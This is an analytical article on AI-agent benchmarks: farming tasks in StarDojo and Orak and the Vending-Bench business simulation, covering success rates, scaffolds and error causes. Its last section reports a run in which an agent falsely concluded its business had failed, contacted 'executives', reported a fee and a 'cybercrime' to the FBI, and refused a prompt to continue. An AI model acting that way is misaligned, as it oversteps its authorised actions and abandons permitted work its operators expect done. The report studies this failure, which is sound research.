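StarDojo's 1,000 tasks fall into five categories: farming, crafting, exploration, combat and social life. Easy tasks have a limit of 30 steps, medium tasks 50 and hard tasks 150. To limit costs, Tan and colleagues ran their experiments mainly on StarDojo-Lite, a set of 100 tasks from the early part of the game. One pass through this set cost about $21 with GPT-4.1 and $39 with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

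The Lite set has 56 easy, 23 medium and 21 hard tasks. Farming accounts for 14 of the easy ones, three of the medium ones and four of the hard ones. In an easy farming task, the agent does one kind of chore a few times, such as tilling five tiles or petting three animals, and usually starts with the tools and supplies it needs. The medium tasks are to clear 30 pieces of debris, to pet eight animals, and to sow a potato after getting hold of the seed. The hard tasks are:

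- growing and harvesting one garlic, with the seeds already in the bag
- collecting three units of milk with a milk pail
- hatching a chicken in an incubator
- earning 50 points of friendship with a cat

The garlic task takes several game days, but the milk task may not, because collecting one unit is among the easy tasks and a farm with enough cows could supply three units in one morning. Only the garlic task requires the agent to tend a crop from seed to harvest, so the benchmark's evidence on that routine comes from three runs per model.

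### Nine commands and one step of history

The agent gets a screenshot, a text listing of the 7×7 tiles around it and a record of one previous step. It can then give up to two commands while the game waits.

StarDojo defines ten basic commands. Nine let the agent move to a tile, use a tool, interact with something, select an item, attach or detach an item, craft, pick a menu option, and open or close a menu. The tenth, "navigate", takes the character straight to a named place. Tan and colleagues switched it off to see whether agents could find their own way around.

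For the same reason, Tan and colleagues also withheld StarDojo's list of everything on the current map, including the crops. With it, an agent stepping out of the farmhouse on day 2 could have read that a garlic was growing and where. They note that the list can improve performance a lot on some tasks, but they wanted the agent to explore by sight.

The record of the previous step contains the last action and its picture but not the model's reasoning, and the published prompt has no place for notes. At every step, the model writes answers to eight questions about open menus, nearby tiles, the toolbar and so on, and then chooses its commands. Those answers are not carried over to the next step. If the model decides on day 1 to water the garlic on four days, it has to reach that decision again at each later step from the task description and what it can see.

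### Results for seven models

Each model attempted every Lite task three times.

| Model | All 100 tasks | Easy farming | Medium farming | Hard farming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12.7% | 31.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.7% | 26.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.3% | 31.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.7% | 28.6% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 7.0% | 26.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 6.7% | 16.7% | 0% | 0% |
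| Gemma 3 27B | 4.0% | 9.5% | 0% | 0% |

The best models succeeded in only 13 of 42 attempts at easy farming tasks. On medium and hard tasks, success rates were close to zero in every category. The seven models together made 483 attempts at medium tasks and succeeded in 12, all of them in exploration. They made 441 attempts at hard tasks and succeeded in none.

The zero scores on medium farming tasks probably have little to do with planning. An agent has 50 steps, or at most 100 commands, to clear 30 pieces of debris. Each piece takes at least one swing of a tool and usually a move, so clearing all 30 takes about 60 commands, not counting tool changes or misses. Tan and colleagues observed that agents often moved only one tile per command. An agent that moves this way could run out of steps even if it understood the task perfectly.

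Each model tried to grow garlic only three times, so a model that could do it half the time would still have a one in eight chance of failing every run. If all seven models had the same chance of success, their 21 failures together would make a rate above about 13% unlikely. These agents were therefore bad at the task, but the data can't show whether some were much more likely to succeed than others.

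### Where the GPT-4.1 agent went wrong

Tan and colleagues sorted the errors of the GPT-4.1 agent into four groups.

| Label | Share of errors | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| Visual understanding | 42% | Failing to locate a target or a doorway, or misjudging whether a tile is tilled, sown, watered or blocked |
| Multimodal reasoning | 21% | Combining picture and text wrongly, such as chopping at a tree that the text listing shows to be out of reach |
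| Long-term planning | 21% | Dropping a plan early, or losing the thread of a task made up of several smaller ones |
| Low-level control | 16% | Moving too cautiously, or giving a command that doesn't do what the agent wants |

The percentages understate how much these labels overlap. In one failed run, the agent had to fertilise five tiles. It gave the "interact" command instead of "use", although the prompt explains the difference, and then carried on as if the fertiliser were in the ground. The agent made an error of control by giving the wrong command and an error of observation by believing that it had worked. Judged only by its result, though, the run looks as if the agent skipped a stage of its plan. An agent that made the same mistakes with a watering can would seem to have forgotten to water.

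Tan and colleagues print three examples of failure, all on tasks that fit into a single game day. Besides the fertiliser run, they show the agent repeatedly digging at a tile it had already tilled, and failing to buy beer because it tried to walk up to the barman instead of speaking to him across the counter.

The shares are therefore hard to apply to the garlic task. Based on the success rates above, about half of the GPT-4.1 agent's failures in the main test (132 of 262) were on easy tasks, so if the sorted errors came from a similar mix, many of them came from short chores. Early errors also hide later ones, because an agent that never finds its plant on day 2 can't show whether it would have forgotten it on day 3. The 21% for planning may therefore understate how often these agents would lose track of a routine if they could see and move reliably.

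An agent can also drop a plan simply because the scaffold throws away the model's reasoning after each step, so the model isn't always to blame. Some of the errors under "long-term planning" might disappear if the model could keep a short note to itself.

### Taking away the text, the picture or the pause

Tan and colleagues then changed what the GPT-4.1 agent received on five tasks, four of them easy and one medium.

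Without the text listing, the agent did worse on all five tasks. It could not work out which tiles it could reach from screenshots alone. In the normal setting, the stronger models used the screenshot to head in roughly the right direction, then switched to the text once it listed the target.

Without the picture, the agent's performance dropped most on tasks that involve walking somewhere, such as putting a parsnip in the shipping bin or going to the bus stop, probably because the text describes only three tiles in each direction. For the garlic task, the agent needs the picture to get from the bed to the field and the text to aim the watering can.

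In the third test, the game clock kept running while the model generated a response. A request to GPT-4.1 could take more than ten seconds, and in a combat task the bug the agent was supposed to kill had often moved away before the sword struck. In the medium task, chopping 20 pieces of wood, the agent could finish in about 2 game hours with pausing but could take over 12 without it. The chopping often ran into the night or another day.

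The speed of the game's clock explains the size of this effect. A day of 20 game hours lasts 14 real minutes, so about 14 game minutes pass during ten seconds of thought. Over 50 steps, that adds up to nearly 12 game hours.

A single crop could survive this. If the day's chores take five steps, the thinking uses a little over an hour of game time, which still leaves most of the day. Agents that think longer have less of the day left. *SPIKE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) timed StarDojo's agent at 48.7 seconds per step when it ran on Qwen3.5-397B, a newer open model, including several model calls per step and some transmission delay. At that speed, each step would take 70 game minutes and a whole day would contain about 17 steps. If the trip to the plant and back is 15 tiles, an agent that moves one tile per command would spend 15 of those steps walking.

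Pausing the game removes this problem, and the main results all come from the paused setting, so the models failed the garlic task even with unlimited time to think.

### Whether the zero shows a limit on planning

There are at least three reasons to doubt that the 0% on hard farming tasks means the models can't plan over several days.

Most importantly, the agents could not do the separate steps reliably. The Lite set includes tilling, sowing, watering and harvesting as separate easy tasks. Suppose an agent completes each with probability 0.31, the best average for easy farming, and growing garlic requires each once. It would then succeed 0.9% of the time, for an expected 0.2 successes in 21 attempts, so even an agent with a flawless plan would probably have scored zero.

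That estimate is too pessimistic in some ways. The garlic task needs one tile instead of five, and 150 steps leave room to try again. The average success rate may also obscure large differences between tasks. Llama 4 Maverick completed exactly four of the 14 easy farming tasks in every pass, so it may have completed the same few reliably and almost never managed the others. But the conclusion holds even under a much more generous assumption. Leaving out the walk to and from bed, if an agent succeeds 70% of the time at each of seven stages (tilling, sowing, four waterings and the harvest), it grows the garlic in 8% of runs, and 21 straight failures would still happen about one time in six.

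Tan and colleagues give a similar explanation. They name long-distance navigation as the main bottleneck for long-term planning, and say that the agents' trouble returning home and sleeping on time to get to the next day greatly limits them on tasks lasting several days.

The second reason is the step limit, combined with one line of the prompt. Tan and colleagues tell the agent to go to bed at night, after 18:00, even if the task is unfinished. This is sensible advice for avoiding exhaustion, but the game pauses while the agent thinks, so reaching evening takes many steps. Chopping the 20 pieces of wood takes about 2 game hours and has a limit of 50 steps. If the agent used all 50, each step took 2.4 game minutes, and the garlic task's 150 steps would last 6 game hours. If it needed only 15, they would last 20 game hours, or one full day. In either case, an agent that stays up until 18:00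 runs out of steps on the first or second day, and the garlic isn't ripe until the fifth.

To harvest the crop within the 150-step limit, the agent has to water it and go straight back to bed four days in a row. Cradle's prompt contained this instruction. The StarDojo prompt has no similar instruction and doesn't mention the step limit, so the agent has no reason to hurry. A strong planner might still realise that it can skip the afternoon, but an agent that follows the bedtime advice literally fails however well it looks after the crop. If the failed garlic runs ended on day 1 or 2, that would point to this cause.

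Walking also uses steps. If the plant is 15 tiles from the bed, an agent moving one tile per command spends nearly 70 of its 150 steps on the nine walks between them. At five tiles per command, it spends about 14.

(The prompt also contains two different instructions for harvesting. In the list of basic facts, the scythe is the tool for harvesting crops. Further down, the agent should use the "interact" command on a ripe crop. Garlic comes out of the ground by hand, so an agent that followed the first instruction would be swinging the wrong tool on day 5.)

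The third reason is memory, since the agent has to work out every morning what it did the day before. Cradle's agent usually succeeded at a similar task with the weaker GPT-4o, but it had a written count of its waterings, the growing time in its prompt, and stored routines for leaving the house and going to bed. StarDojo's agent had none of these, though it had the text listing and a game clock that paused while it decided what to do. Any of the missing aids could explain much of the difference. In the Orak benchmark, agents with simpler commands got the opposite result in the same game.

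StarDojo's main test doesn't show whether the models could plan a season, because the agents ran into other obstacles first. An agent with perfect sight and control might still fail the garlic task by forgetting a watering. The tests that removed text, pictures or pausing covered only short tasks. The benchmark has the settings for a better test. Researchers could switch on "navigate" and the map listing, let the model keep notes, state the step limit, and run the garlic task again.

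### Runs with models from 2026

At least two groups have since run newer models on the Lite set. Jiang and colleagues reran StarDojo's own agent and Cradle on Qwen3.5-397B and compared them with their own scaffold, SPIKE. SPIKE calls a computationally intensive planning routine at regular intervals (by default after four steps without it), and sooner if something seems to have changed or gone wrong, such as a new scene, a stall or a repeated action. A routine that uses less computation handles the steps in between. *PhyAgentOS* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a software layer for robots and game agents that keeps its state and past lessons in readable files. The agent in that test ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and received only text.

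| Scaffold | Model | All 100 tasks | All farming tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarDojo | GPT-4.1 (2025 result) | 12.7% | 20.6% |
| StarDojo | Qwen3.5-397B | 12.3% | 20.6% |
| Cradle | Qwen3.5-397B | 13.0% | 25.4% |
| SPIKE | Qwen3.5-397B | 18.0% | 34.9% |
| SPIKE | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.7% | |
| SPIKE | GPT-5.4 | 20.3% | |
| PhyAgentOS | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22.0% | |

The first two rows show that on StarDojo's own scaffold, Qwen3.5, a 2026 model, scored almost the same as the best model of spring 2025. It did beat its predecessor, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which scored 6.7%, so newer models do help somewhat. But changing the scaffold while keeping Qwen3.5 raised the farming score from 20.6% to 34.9%, a bigger gain than any newer model has shown on the original scaffold.

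Part of that gain comes from memory. SPIKE stores actions that worked in similar situations, along with a graph of which action led from one state to another. When Jiang and colleagues replaced these stores with a short window of recent steps and some progress notes, the overall score fell from 18.0% to 12.3%. The stores also added 3.6 points to a version with only the planning routine, and the same to a version with only the one that uses less compute. These results support the view that StarDojo's agent suffers from having so little history. They are weaker support for the idea that it forgets its crops, because SPIKE's stores mainly help it reuse actions that worked before, not keep track of what is growing where.

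Movement remained a problem. With Qwen3.5 on StarDojo's scaffold, 28% of steps contained a blocked move or an empty action. SPIKE with GPT-5.4 reduced this to about 20%.

It is unclear whether any of the SPIKE agents finished a hard farming task. The farming score of 34.9% corresponds to 22 successes in 63 attempts, and 42 of those attempts were at easy tasks, so all the successes could have been on easy tasks. But the GPT-5.4 agent used only 4,630 steps, while a pass in which every task runs to its limit takes 5,980. If its twenty or so successes were all on easy tasks, they could have saved at most about 610 steps. Some longer runs must therefore have ended early, either because the agent completed the task or because the run broke off, and Jiang and colleagues' rules allow for both.

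Liu and colleagues do give results by difficulty. Their agent completed 21 easy tasks (37.5%), one medium task (3.7%) and no hard ones. (The percentages imply 27 medium tasks and 17 hard ones, so the split seems to differ a little from the original.) PhyAgentOS includes a component that checks whether an action achieved its goal, not just whether it ended, which the fertiliser run lacked. The agent has the highest overall score in the table, but its results still resemble those of 2025, with some success on short chores and almost none on anything longer.

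Nobody seems to have published StarDojo results for the models that came after these, including the GPT-6 and Gemini 4 models that played ASIWorld.

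## The Orak benchmark: thirteen days of farming with simple commands

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet never grew a garlic in StarDojo, but both ran a small farm at a profit in another test built on the same game. *Orak* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 12 well-known video games, including Stardew Valley. In the farming task, the agent has to earn as much money as it can from crops in the first 13 days of spring. Each command completes a whole chore, such as watering every plant, and the agent receives updated written descriptions of the farm. It mostly has to decide what to plant, how much, and when, because it doesn't have to find tiles on the screen or aim tools.

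Eight people rated how much each game in Orak demands of a player. They rated Stardew Valley high on long-term planning and rule following but lower on spatial reasoning and error handling, which Park and colleagues consider less critical for earning money from crops.

### Money, seeds and energy

The character starts day 1 with 200 gold, and the score depends on the profit at the end of day 13. The Egg Festival is held that day, and players can buy seeds there for strawberries, a more profitable crop. Until then, the agent can choose from four kinds of seed.

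| Seed | Price | Crop sells for | Days to grow | Last useful sowing day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsnip | 20 | 35 | 4 | 9 |
| Potato | 50 | 80, with a 20% chance of extra yield | 6 | 7 |
| Cauliflower | 80 | 175 | 12 | 1 |
| Green bean | 60 | 40 | 10, then every 3 | 3 |

The 12 nights between day 1 and day 13 are exactly enough for three rounds of parsnips, two of potatoes or one of cauliflower, so an agent that wants the full number of rounds can't lose a night. Green beans lose money because a plant sown on day 1 gives its first harvest on day 11 and its second on day 14, which is too late. The agent spends 60 gold on the seed and gets back only 40.

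Park and colleagues also cut the character's energy from the usual 270 points to 50 to force the agent to ration it. Tilling or watering one tile uses 2 points. If energy falls to 0, the character starts the next day with 26 points instead of 50. At −15, the character also loses a tenth of its money.

### Eight commands

The agent can give up to two commands per step and has 150 steps. The eight commands are:

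- leave the house
- go home and sleep
- buy a given number of seeds
- sell all harvested crops
- till a given number of tiles
- plant all the seeds in the bag, as far as there are tilled tiles for them
- water every plant that is still dry
- harvest every ripe crop

The software handles the walking, the choice of tool and the trip to the shop. It tills tiles in a fixed order from a set starting point, so the agent never chooses a location. Watering 24 plants a day would empty a 40-charge can on the second day, and none of the commands refills it, so presumably the software does this too.

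The written description gives the date, the weather, the character's location, energy and money, and the bag's contents. For each crop, it lists the days left until harvest and whether it has been watered. The prompt also contains the figures for each seed and the energy rules. Unlike StarDojo's agent, Orak's can read at every step what it has sown and how long each crop takes to grow, so the task hardly tests memory. The game pauses while the model generates its answer.

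### Scores

Park and colleagues express each profit as a percentage of 956 gold, the profit a human expert made. The table converts the scores back into gold.

| Player | Score | Approximate profit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.3 | 882 |
| GPT-4o | 81.4 | 778 |
| Human novices | 69.8 | 667 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.1 | 632 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.2 | 566 |
| o3-mini | 55.1 | 527 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53.6 | 512 |
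| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.9 | 391 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 18.0 | 172 |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.1 | 154 |
| Six open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters | 0 | 0 |

These scores come from the main text of *Orak*. The appendix gives higher scores for the same comparison, such as 95.7 for GPT-4o, because it divides by an older expert profit of 813 gold. The ranking is the same in both.

Each model's score is the average of three runs, and the human score is the average of three novices' scores, so small differences mean little. The 11-point gap between GPT-5 and GPT-4o could be due to chance. The novices' scores varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 20 points.

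The scores in the middle of the table are more informative about long routines than those at the top. An agent with 200 gold can expect to earn at most about 220 gold from a single sowing, by planting two cauliflowers and two parsnips. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 512, so at least in its better runs it must have harvested and sold a crop, bought new seed and harvested a second crop before the deadline. No model completed this kind of production chain in StarDojo. With a scaffold that handled seeing and acting, models from early 2025 could evidently keep a farming routine going for 12 nights.

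The GPT-4o in this test is the May 2024 version, the one that Cradle's developers used to grow a single parsnip with key presses.

### Why parsnips win

According to Park and colleagues, the best strategy is to plant parsnips every four days, buying as many seeds as possible on days 1 and 5 and exactly 24 on day 9.

It is surprising that the cheapest crop should win, because it earns the least per plant. A parsnip plant earns 15 gold after the cost of the seed. A potato plant earns 30, or 46 on average if the extra yield is one more potato, and a cauliflower earns 95. An agent that compares profit per plant would choose cauliflower, or potatoes if cauliflower seemed too slow.

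But at the start, the agent has little money and plenty of room in the field, so what matters is how fast its money grows. Parsnips turn 20 gold into 35 in four days, and the agent can put the proceeds back into seed twice. If nothing else limited it, three rounds would multiply its money by about 5.4 (1.75 × 1.75 × 1.75). Two rounds of potatoes would multiply it by about 3.7, and one round of cauliflower by about 2.2. To see the advantage of parsnips on day 1, the agent has to consider what the money from the first harvest will buy.

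Here is the full plan at the prices listed above. Park and colleagues give the sowing days and the 24-seed limit, and the sums are calculated here from their rules.

| Day | Money after selling | Parsnip seeds bought | Energy used that day | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 10 | 40 (till 10, water 10) | 0 |
| 5 | 350 | 17 | 48 (till 7, water 17) | 10 |
| 9 | 605 | 24 | 48 (water 24) | 125 |
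| 13 | 965 | none | none | 965 |

On days 1 and 5, money limits how many seeds the agent can grow. By day 9, the agent can afford 30 seeds but has energy for only 24. If it again spends all its money, which worked on days 1 and 5, it will buy too many.

The plan also requires the agent to till land before it has the money for the seeds. After the second harvest, the field has 17 tilled tiles (they stay tilled when the crop comes out), and the third sowing needs 24. Watering 24 plants on day 9 leaves 2 points of energy, so tilling even one tile that day would exhaust the character. The agent has to till the other seven beforehand, for instance on day 8, when watering 17 plants leaves 16 points and tilling seven tiles uses 14.

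Forgetting to water once can ruin the plan because the schedule has no slack. If the agent forgets on day 3, it harvests on day 6 instead of day 5 and sells the second crop on day 10, when it has 605 gold. No seed planted then can ripen by day 13. If the agent notices this and buys no more seeds, it ends with a profit of 405 gold, or 42 points. If it buys 24 more seeds, it ends with 125 gold, less than it started with.

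### The twenty-fifth seed

Park and colleagues explain that the limit is 24 seeds because watering more plants than that uses up the character's energy, leaving too little for the next day, and the crop isn't ready by day 13. They don't quantify the loss, but it can be calculated from their rules.

Suppose the agent buys 25 parsnip seeds on day 9 and plants them on tiles it has already tilled. Watering them takes 50 points of energy and leaves it with 0. It wakes on day 10 with 26 points, enough to water 13 plants. This uses up its energy again, so it also starts days 11 and 12 with 26 points. The 13 parsnips it waters every day ripen on time, and the other 12 miss the deadline.

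| | 24 seeds | 25 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Energy left after watering on day 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Energy on the morning of day 10 | 50 | 26 |
| Plants watered on day 10 | 24 | 13 |
| Parsnips ripe on day 13 | 24 | 13 |
| Sales on day 13, in gold | 840 | 455 |
| Final money, in gold | 965 | 560 |

One extra seed, which costs 20 gold and might have brought in 35, reduces the final total by 405 gold. Stopping early on day 10 doesn't recover the loss. If the agent watered only 12 plants that day to keep 2 energy points in reserve, it would wake on day 11 with full energy, but the other 13 plants would be a day behind, with no spare day to catch up.

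These calculations assume dry weather and that watering stops when energy reaches 0. According to the Stardew Valley Wiki, tools keep working below 0 until the character passes out at −15. If Orak's watering command also works below 0, it would reach 21 plants before the character passed out, and four would still be late. Each collapse would cost the player a tenth of their money.

The mistake would do much less harm to an agent that waters tile by tile. After 24 plants, it could see that it had 2 energy points left, leave the last plant dry, and lose only one parsnip. The game also warns human players when their energy first falls below 15, according to the Stardew Valley Wiki. Orak's watering command has no setting for the number of plants, so once 25 seeds are in the ground, the agent can water all of them or none. It has to calculate the energy needed for watering before it plants, because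 it can't correct the error while watering.

### What the models got wrong

Park and colleagues report that none of the models fully followed the parsnip strategy. Most models often picked less profitable crops, such as potatoes. These findings may not apply to GPT-5, the highest scorer, because the discussion accompanies an appendix table of 12 models that doesn't include it.

An agent that spends its 200 gold on four potato seeds on day 1 earns about 384 gold from the harvest on day 7. It can then buy seven more seeds and finish day 13 with about 706 gold, a profit of roughly 506, or 53 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini scored close to this, at 53.6 and 55.1. The match may be a coincidence, but the estimate shows that an agent can look after its plants perfectly and still place in the middle of the table because of the seeds it bought on day 1.

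The small open models failed for more basic reasons. Five of the six didn't produce valid commands. Qwen2.5-7B did, but it scheduled its crops so badly that they weren't ready on day 13. It must have spent money on seeds and earned nothing back, yet it scored 0 rather than a negative number, which suggests that losses count as zero. If so, GPT-4o mini must have scored about 48 once and 0 twice, since its three runs averaged 16.1 with a standard deviation of 27.8.

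It is hard to tell from a score how closely a model followed the plan. Carried out perfectly, the parsnip strategy earns 765 gold at the listed prices, which is 80 points. GPT-4o averaged 81.4 points without following the strategy, and the expert made 956 gold, so the farm must have brought in money that the price list leaves out. Higher-quality crops sell for more in Stardew Valley, which may explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it so early in the game.

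### With and without planning and reflection

The default agent in this task calls the model three times per step, first to judge whether the last action worked (reflection), then to pick the next small job (planning), and finally to choose the commands. The first two calls are much like Cradle's self-reflection and task inference. The agent also keeps a memory between steps.

"Planning" has a narrow meaning here. In the planning prompt that Park and colleagues print for a fighting game in the same benchmark, the model has to propose a job that takes only a few actions. If the farming prompt works the same way, the model has to analyse how to finish the whole task before choosing the next job, but it doesn't have to produce a schedule for all 13 days.

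Park and colleagues ran GPT-4o with and without these two calls. The scores again come from the main text.

| GPT-4o agent | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 34.5 | 29.9 |
| Reflection only | 15.6 | 4.5 |
| Planning only | 54.9 | 20.2 |
| Reflection and planning | 81.4 | 4.8 |

Adding planning to an agent that already reflects raised its score by 66 points, far more than the variation between runs could explain. Park and colleagues attribute the gain to the task's need for accurate seed selection and scheduling. The other comparisons are less certain. Reflection alone seems to lower the score, but the agent with neither reflection nor planning varied so much between runs that the difference could be chance. Its results would fit one run scoring 0 and two scoring about 52, though other combinations are possible.

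The same thing happened in the strategy game StarCraft II. GPT-4o won all four matches with both planning and reflection, two of four with planning alone, two of four with neither, and none with reflection alone. This may be because checking whether the last action worked doesn't help an agent whose actions nearly always work but follow a poor plan. On this farm, watering commands rarely fail, so reflection has few errors to correct. Checking should matter more in Cradle, where a swing could easily miss its tile.

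Some of the gain may come from more computation, since the full agent can reason about the farm three times per step instead of once. A fairer test would give the simplest agent as much text for reasoning as the full agent gets. The extra calls didn't help Llama 3.2 3B, which scored 0 in all four versions.

GPT-4o's lead over newer models is weak evidence that it plans better. For each game, Park and colleagues picked whichever of four agent scaffolds worked best with GPT-4o, then used it for every model. Some of the other models, which include Claude and Gemini, might have scored higher with a different scaffold.

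### The same farm from a screenshot

Park and colleagues then replaced the written description with a screenshot, or supplied both. The commands stayed the same.

| Model | Text only | Screenshot only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.4 | 0 | 41.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.2 | 7.6 | 60.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53.6 | 0 | 49.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 15.2 | 0 | 26.9 |

With only a screenshot, three of the four models earned nothing, and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept about an eighth of its score. Park and colleagues blame the difficulty of reading the screen. Wet soil is only slightly darker than dry soil, and the date, which the schedule depends on, appears in small type in the upper right corner. Poor aim can't be the cause, because the models still had commands that watered and harvested the whole field.

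In principle, an agent could follow the parsnip plan without looking at the screen. The plan takes about 50 commands: buy, till, plant, water and sleep on day 1, then go out, water and sleep on each of the next three days, and so on. A short program that issued them in order could earn about 765 gold at the listed prices, more than most of the models made with a full description of the farm. The agents had the rules they needed to write such a list, but they chose their commands one step at a time, based on what they took the current state to be. An agent that misread the date or the state of the field could therefore lose track of where it was in the schedule.

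GPT-4o also did worse with both text and a screenshot than with text alone. Its average score fell by about half, even though it had lost no information, and its runs became much less consistent, with the standard deviation rising from 5 points to 22. Park and colleagues suggest that some models have trouble combining the two inputs or get distracted by irrelevant detail in the picture. If so, poor vision can hurt a model's planning even when the model doesn't need the picture.

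### How much the commands explain

The contrast with StarDojo is large, but the simple commands are only one of several differences. Orak's agent also has the written state of every crop, the growing times in its prompt, a memory and a separate planning call. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their preprocessed text, which leaves out information the player doesn't need, makes the games easier for language models. The screenshot test shows that simple commands alone are not enough. To measure the effect of the commands, researchers would have to keep the written description but make the agent move and use its tools tile by tile, which neither benchmark has done on this task.

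The parsnip plan involves 51 plants, each watered on four days, which makes 204 waterings. Sowing and harvesting take another 102 actions and tilling takes 24, for a total of 330 actions, not counting walking. At StarDojo's rate of two commands per step, that is 165 steps, more than the 150 StarDojo allows for its hardest tasks. In Orak, 12 commands do all 204 waterings, and the whole plan could be carried out several times within 150 steps.

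Using fewer commands gives an agent fewer chances to make a mistake but makes each mistake more serious. An agent that waters tile by tile and misses 1% of the time would skip about two of the 204 waterings, delaying a plant or two. An agent that forgets Orak's watering command once delays the entire field and loses the third harvest, because the calendar has no slack. The models that made several hundred gold probably forgot the command rarely, if at all. Remembering it is easier when the description lists the dry plants at every step.

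GPT-5, released in August 2025, seems to be the newest model with a published score on this task. A public competition has since used Orak, but only with other games. According to AIcrowd's *Final Results & Winner Announcement*, 117 teams submitted 685 agents to play Super Mario, Pokémon Red, StarCraft II and 2048. Rerunning the farming task with current models might not separate them well, because GPT-5 already came within 8 points of the expert. Rerunning the screenshot version, where the best score so far is 7.6, would be more informative.

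## Vending-Bench: a simulated business run day by day

In Vending-Bench, a test from the company Andon Labs, a language-model agent runs a vending machine for simulated months, whereas Orak's farming task ends after 13 days. The agent orders drinks and snacks, restocks the machine, sets prices, collects the cash and pays a small daily fee. Each job takes a command or two, and the agent receives everything as text, so it never has to read a screen or aim a tool. As in the farming games, the agent must repeat a simple routine day after day, but the test avoids most of the problems with seeing and moving that made StarDojo's results hard to interpret.

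A missed day also does much less harm here than on a farm with a deadline. If nobody restocks the machine on Tuesday, the business loses some of Tuesday's sales. The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day, so it could do nothing for 250 days before running out of money. Occasional lapses should therefore hardly matter, but in 2025 many runs failed because the agents stopped doing the routine altogether.

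### The machine, the tools and the notes

The vending machine in *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) has twelve slots, six for small items and six for large ones. The agent finds wholesalers with a search engine and emails them its orders. GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies, using facts about real companies. The goods reach the agent's storage a few days later, and the agent gets an email when they arrive.

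A second agent, the sub-agent, stands in for a person at the machine. On the main agent's instructions, it moves goods from storage into the machine, sets prices and collects cash. Each command takes between five minutes and five hours of simulated time, and the main agent can also skip to the next day. Every morning the main agent receives a list of what customers bought. The simulation calculates those sales by taking each product's base demand, lowering it if the price is too high, and adjusting it for the weekday, season, weather and choice of products.

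At each step, the model sees the last 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of its history. For anything older, it has a scratchpad, a store of labelled entries and a database it can search by meaning. This agent has to decide to look something up, whereas Cradle's scaffold gave the model the episodic summary at every step. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary in the scratchpad every day but never read one back.

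A run lasts 2,000 messages, but ends early if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. Most runs took five to ten hours and used about 25 million tokens. The score is the agent's net worth, which is its cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold stock.

### Large profits in some runs, no sales in others

Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. For comparison, one person who had never seen the task did the same job for five hours through a chat window.

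| Player | Average net worth | Worst run | Fewest units sold in a run | Average day on which sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 0 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 0 | 86 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 | 67 (end of run) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 0 | 35 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 65 | 71 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 0 | 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 0 | 8 |
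| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | 0 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 108 | 65 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 118 | 25 |

Results varied widely between runs of the same model, which the averages don't show. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made money in three of its five runs. The other two ended at or below the starting $500, so the three profitable runs must have averaged about $3,375. Gemini 1.5 Flash had one good run, which must have ended between $860 and $955. Its other four failed within days without making a sale.

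In its best run, Sonnet tracked how many units of each product were left and how fast they sold, and it worked out that weekends were busier. But when the machine ran low, it ordered new goods instead of restocking from its own storage, so unsold stock piled up, which the net worth score counted.

The human's average was lower, but that run covered only 67 days, while o3-mini's longest lasted 222, so the models had more time to earn. The person also kept selling until the end, which no model did on average. When asked about the risk of bankruptcy, the person thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt, however many times they repeated the run.

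Lack of money doesn't explain why sales stopped. The lowest final total in the table was still $157 in cash and stock. When Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee for GPT-4o mini, the model sold no more than before and seemed to get stuck waiting for the next day.

### From a late delivery to a closed business

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, which covered about 18 simulated days, went wrong over a delivery. The confirmation email for an order gives an expected arrival date, but the agent starts work in the morning and the goods may not arrive until later that day. Sonnet assumed its order had arrived and told the sub-agent to stock the machine. The sub-agent reported an error because the goods weren't in storage.

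The agent also wrongly assumed that the business would fail after ten days without sales, so an ordinary delay looked like an emergency with a deadline. The business actually fails after ten days of unpaid fees.

| Message | What the agent took to be true | What it did | What could have corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 190 | The goods are in storage | Ordered a restock, which failed | The delivery email, or a look at storage that evening |
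| 190–193 | The system has broken down | Searched for emergency contacts and wrote to "executives" | The same, since the goods were only late |
| 245 | Less than a day remains before the business fails | Announced that it was closing | The real rule, and the money in its account |
| 311 | The business no longer exists | Reported the next $2 fee as an unauthorised charge | The fee, which showed that the business was still running |
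| 359 | Someone is stealing from a closed account | Reported a cybercrime to the FBI | The same |
| 391 | There is nothing left to run | Refused an automatic prompt to carry on | Any working command, such as a check of storage |

The closure depended on both mistakes. The false belief about the delivery caused the crisis, and the misremembered rule gave the agent its reason to give up that week. The complaint about the fee and the report to the FBI depended only on the closure. By that point, news that the goods had arrived might not have helped, because the agent no longer thought it had a machine to put them in.

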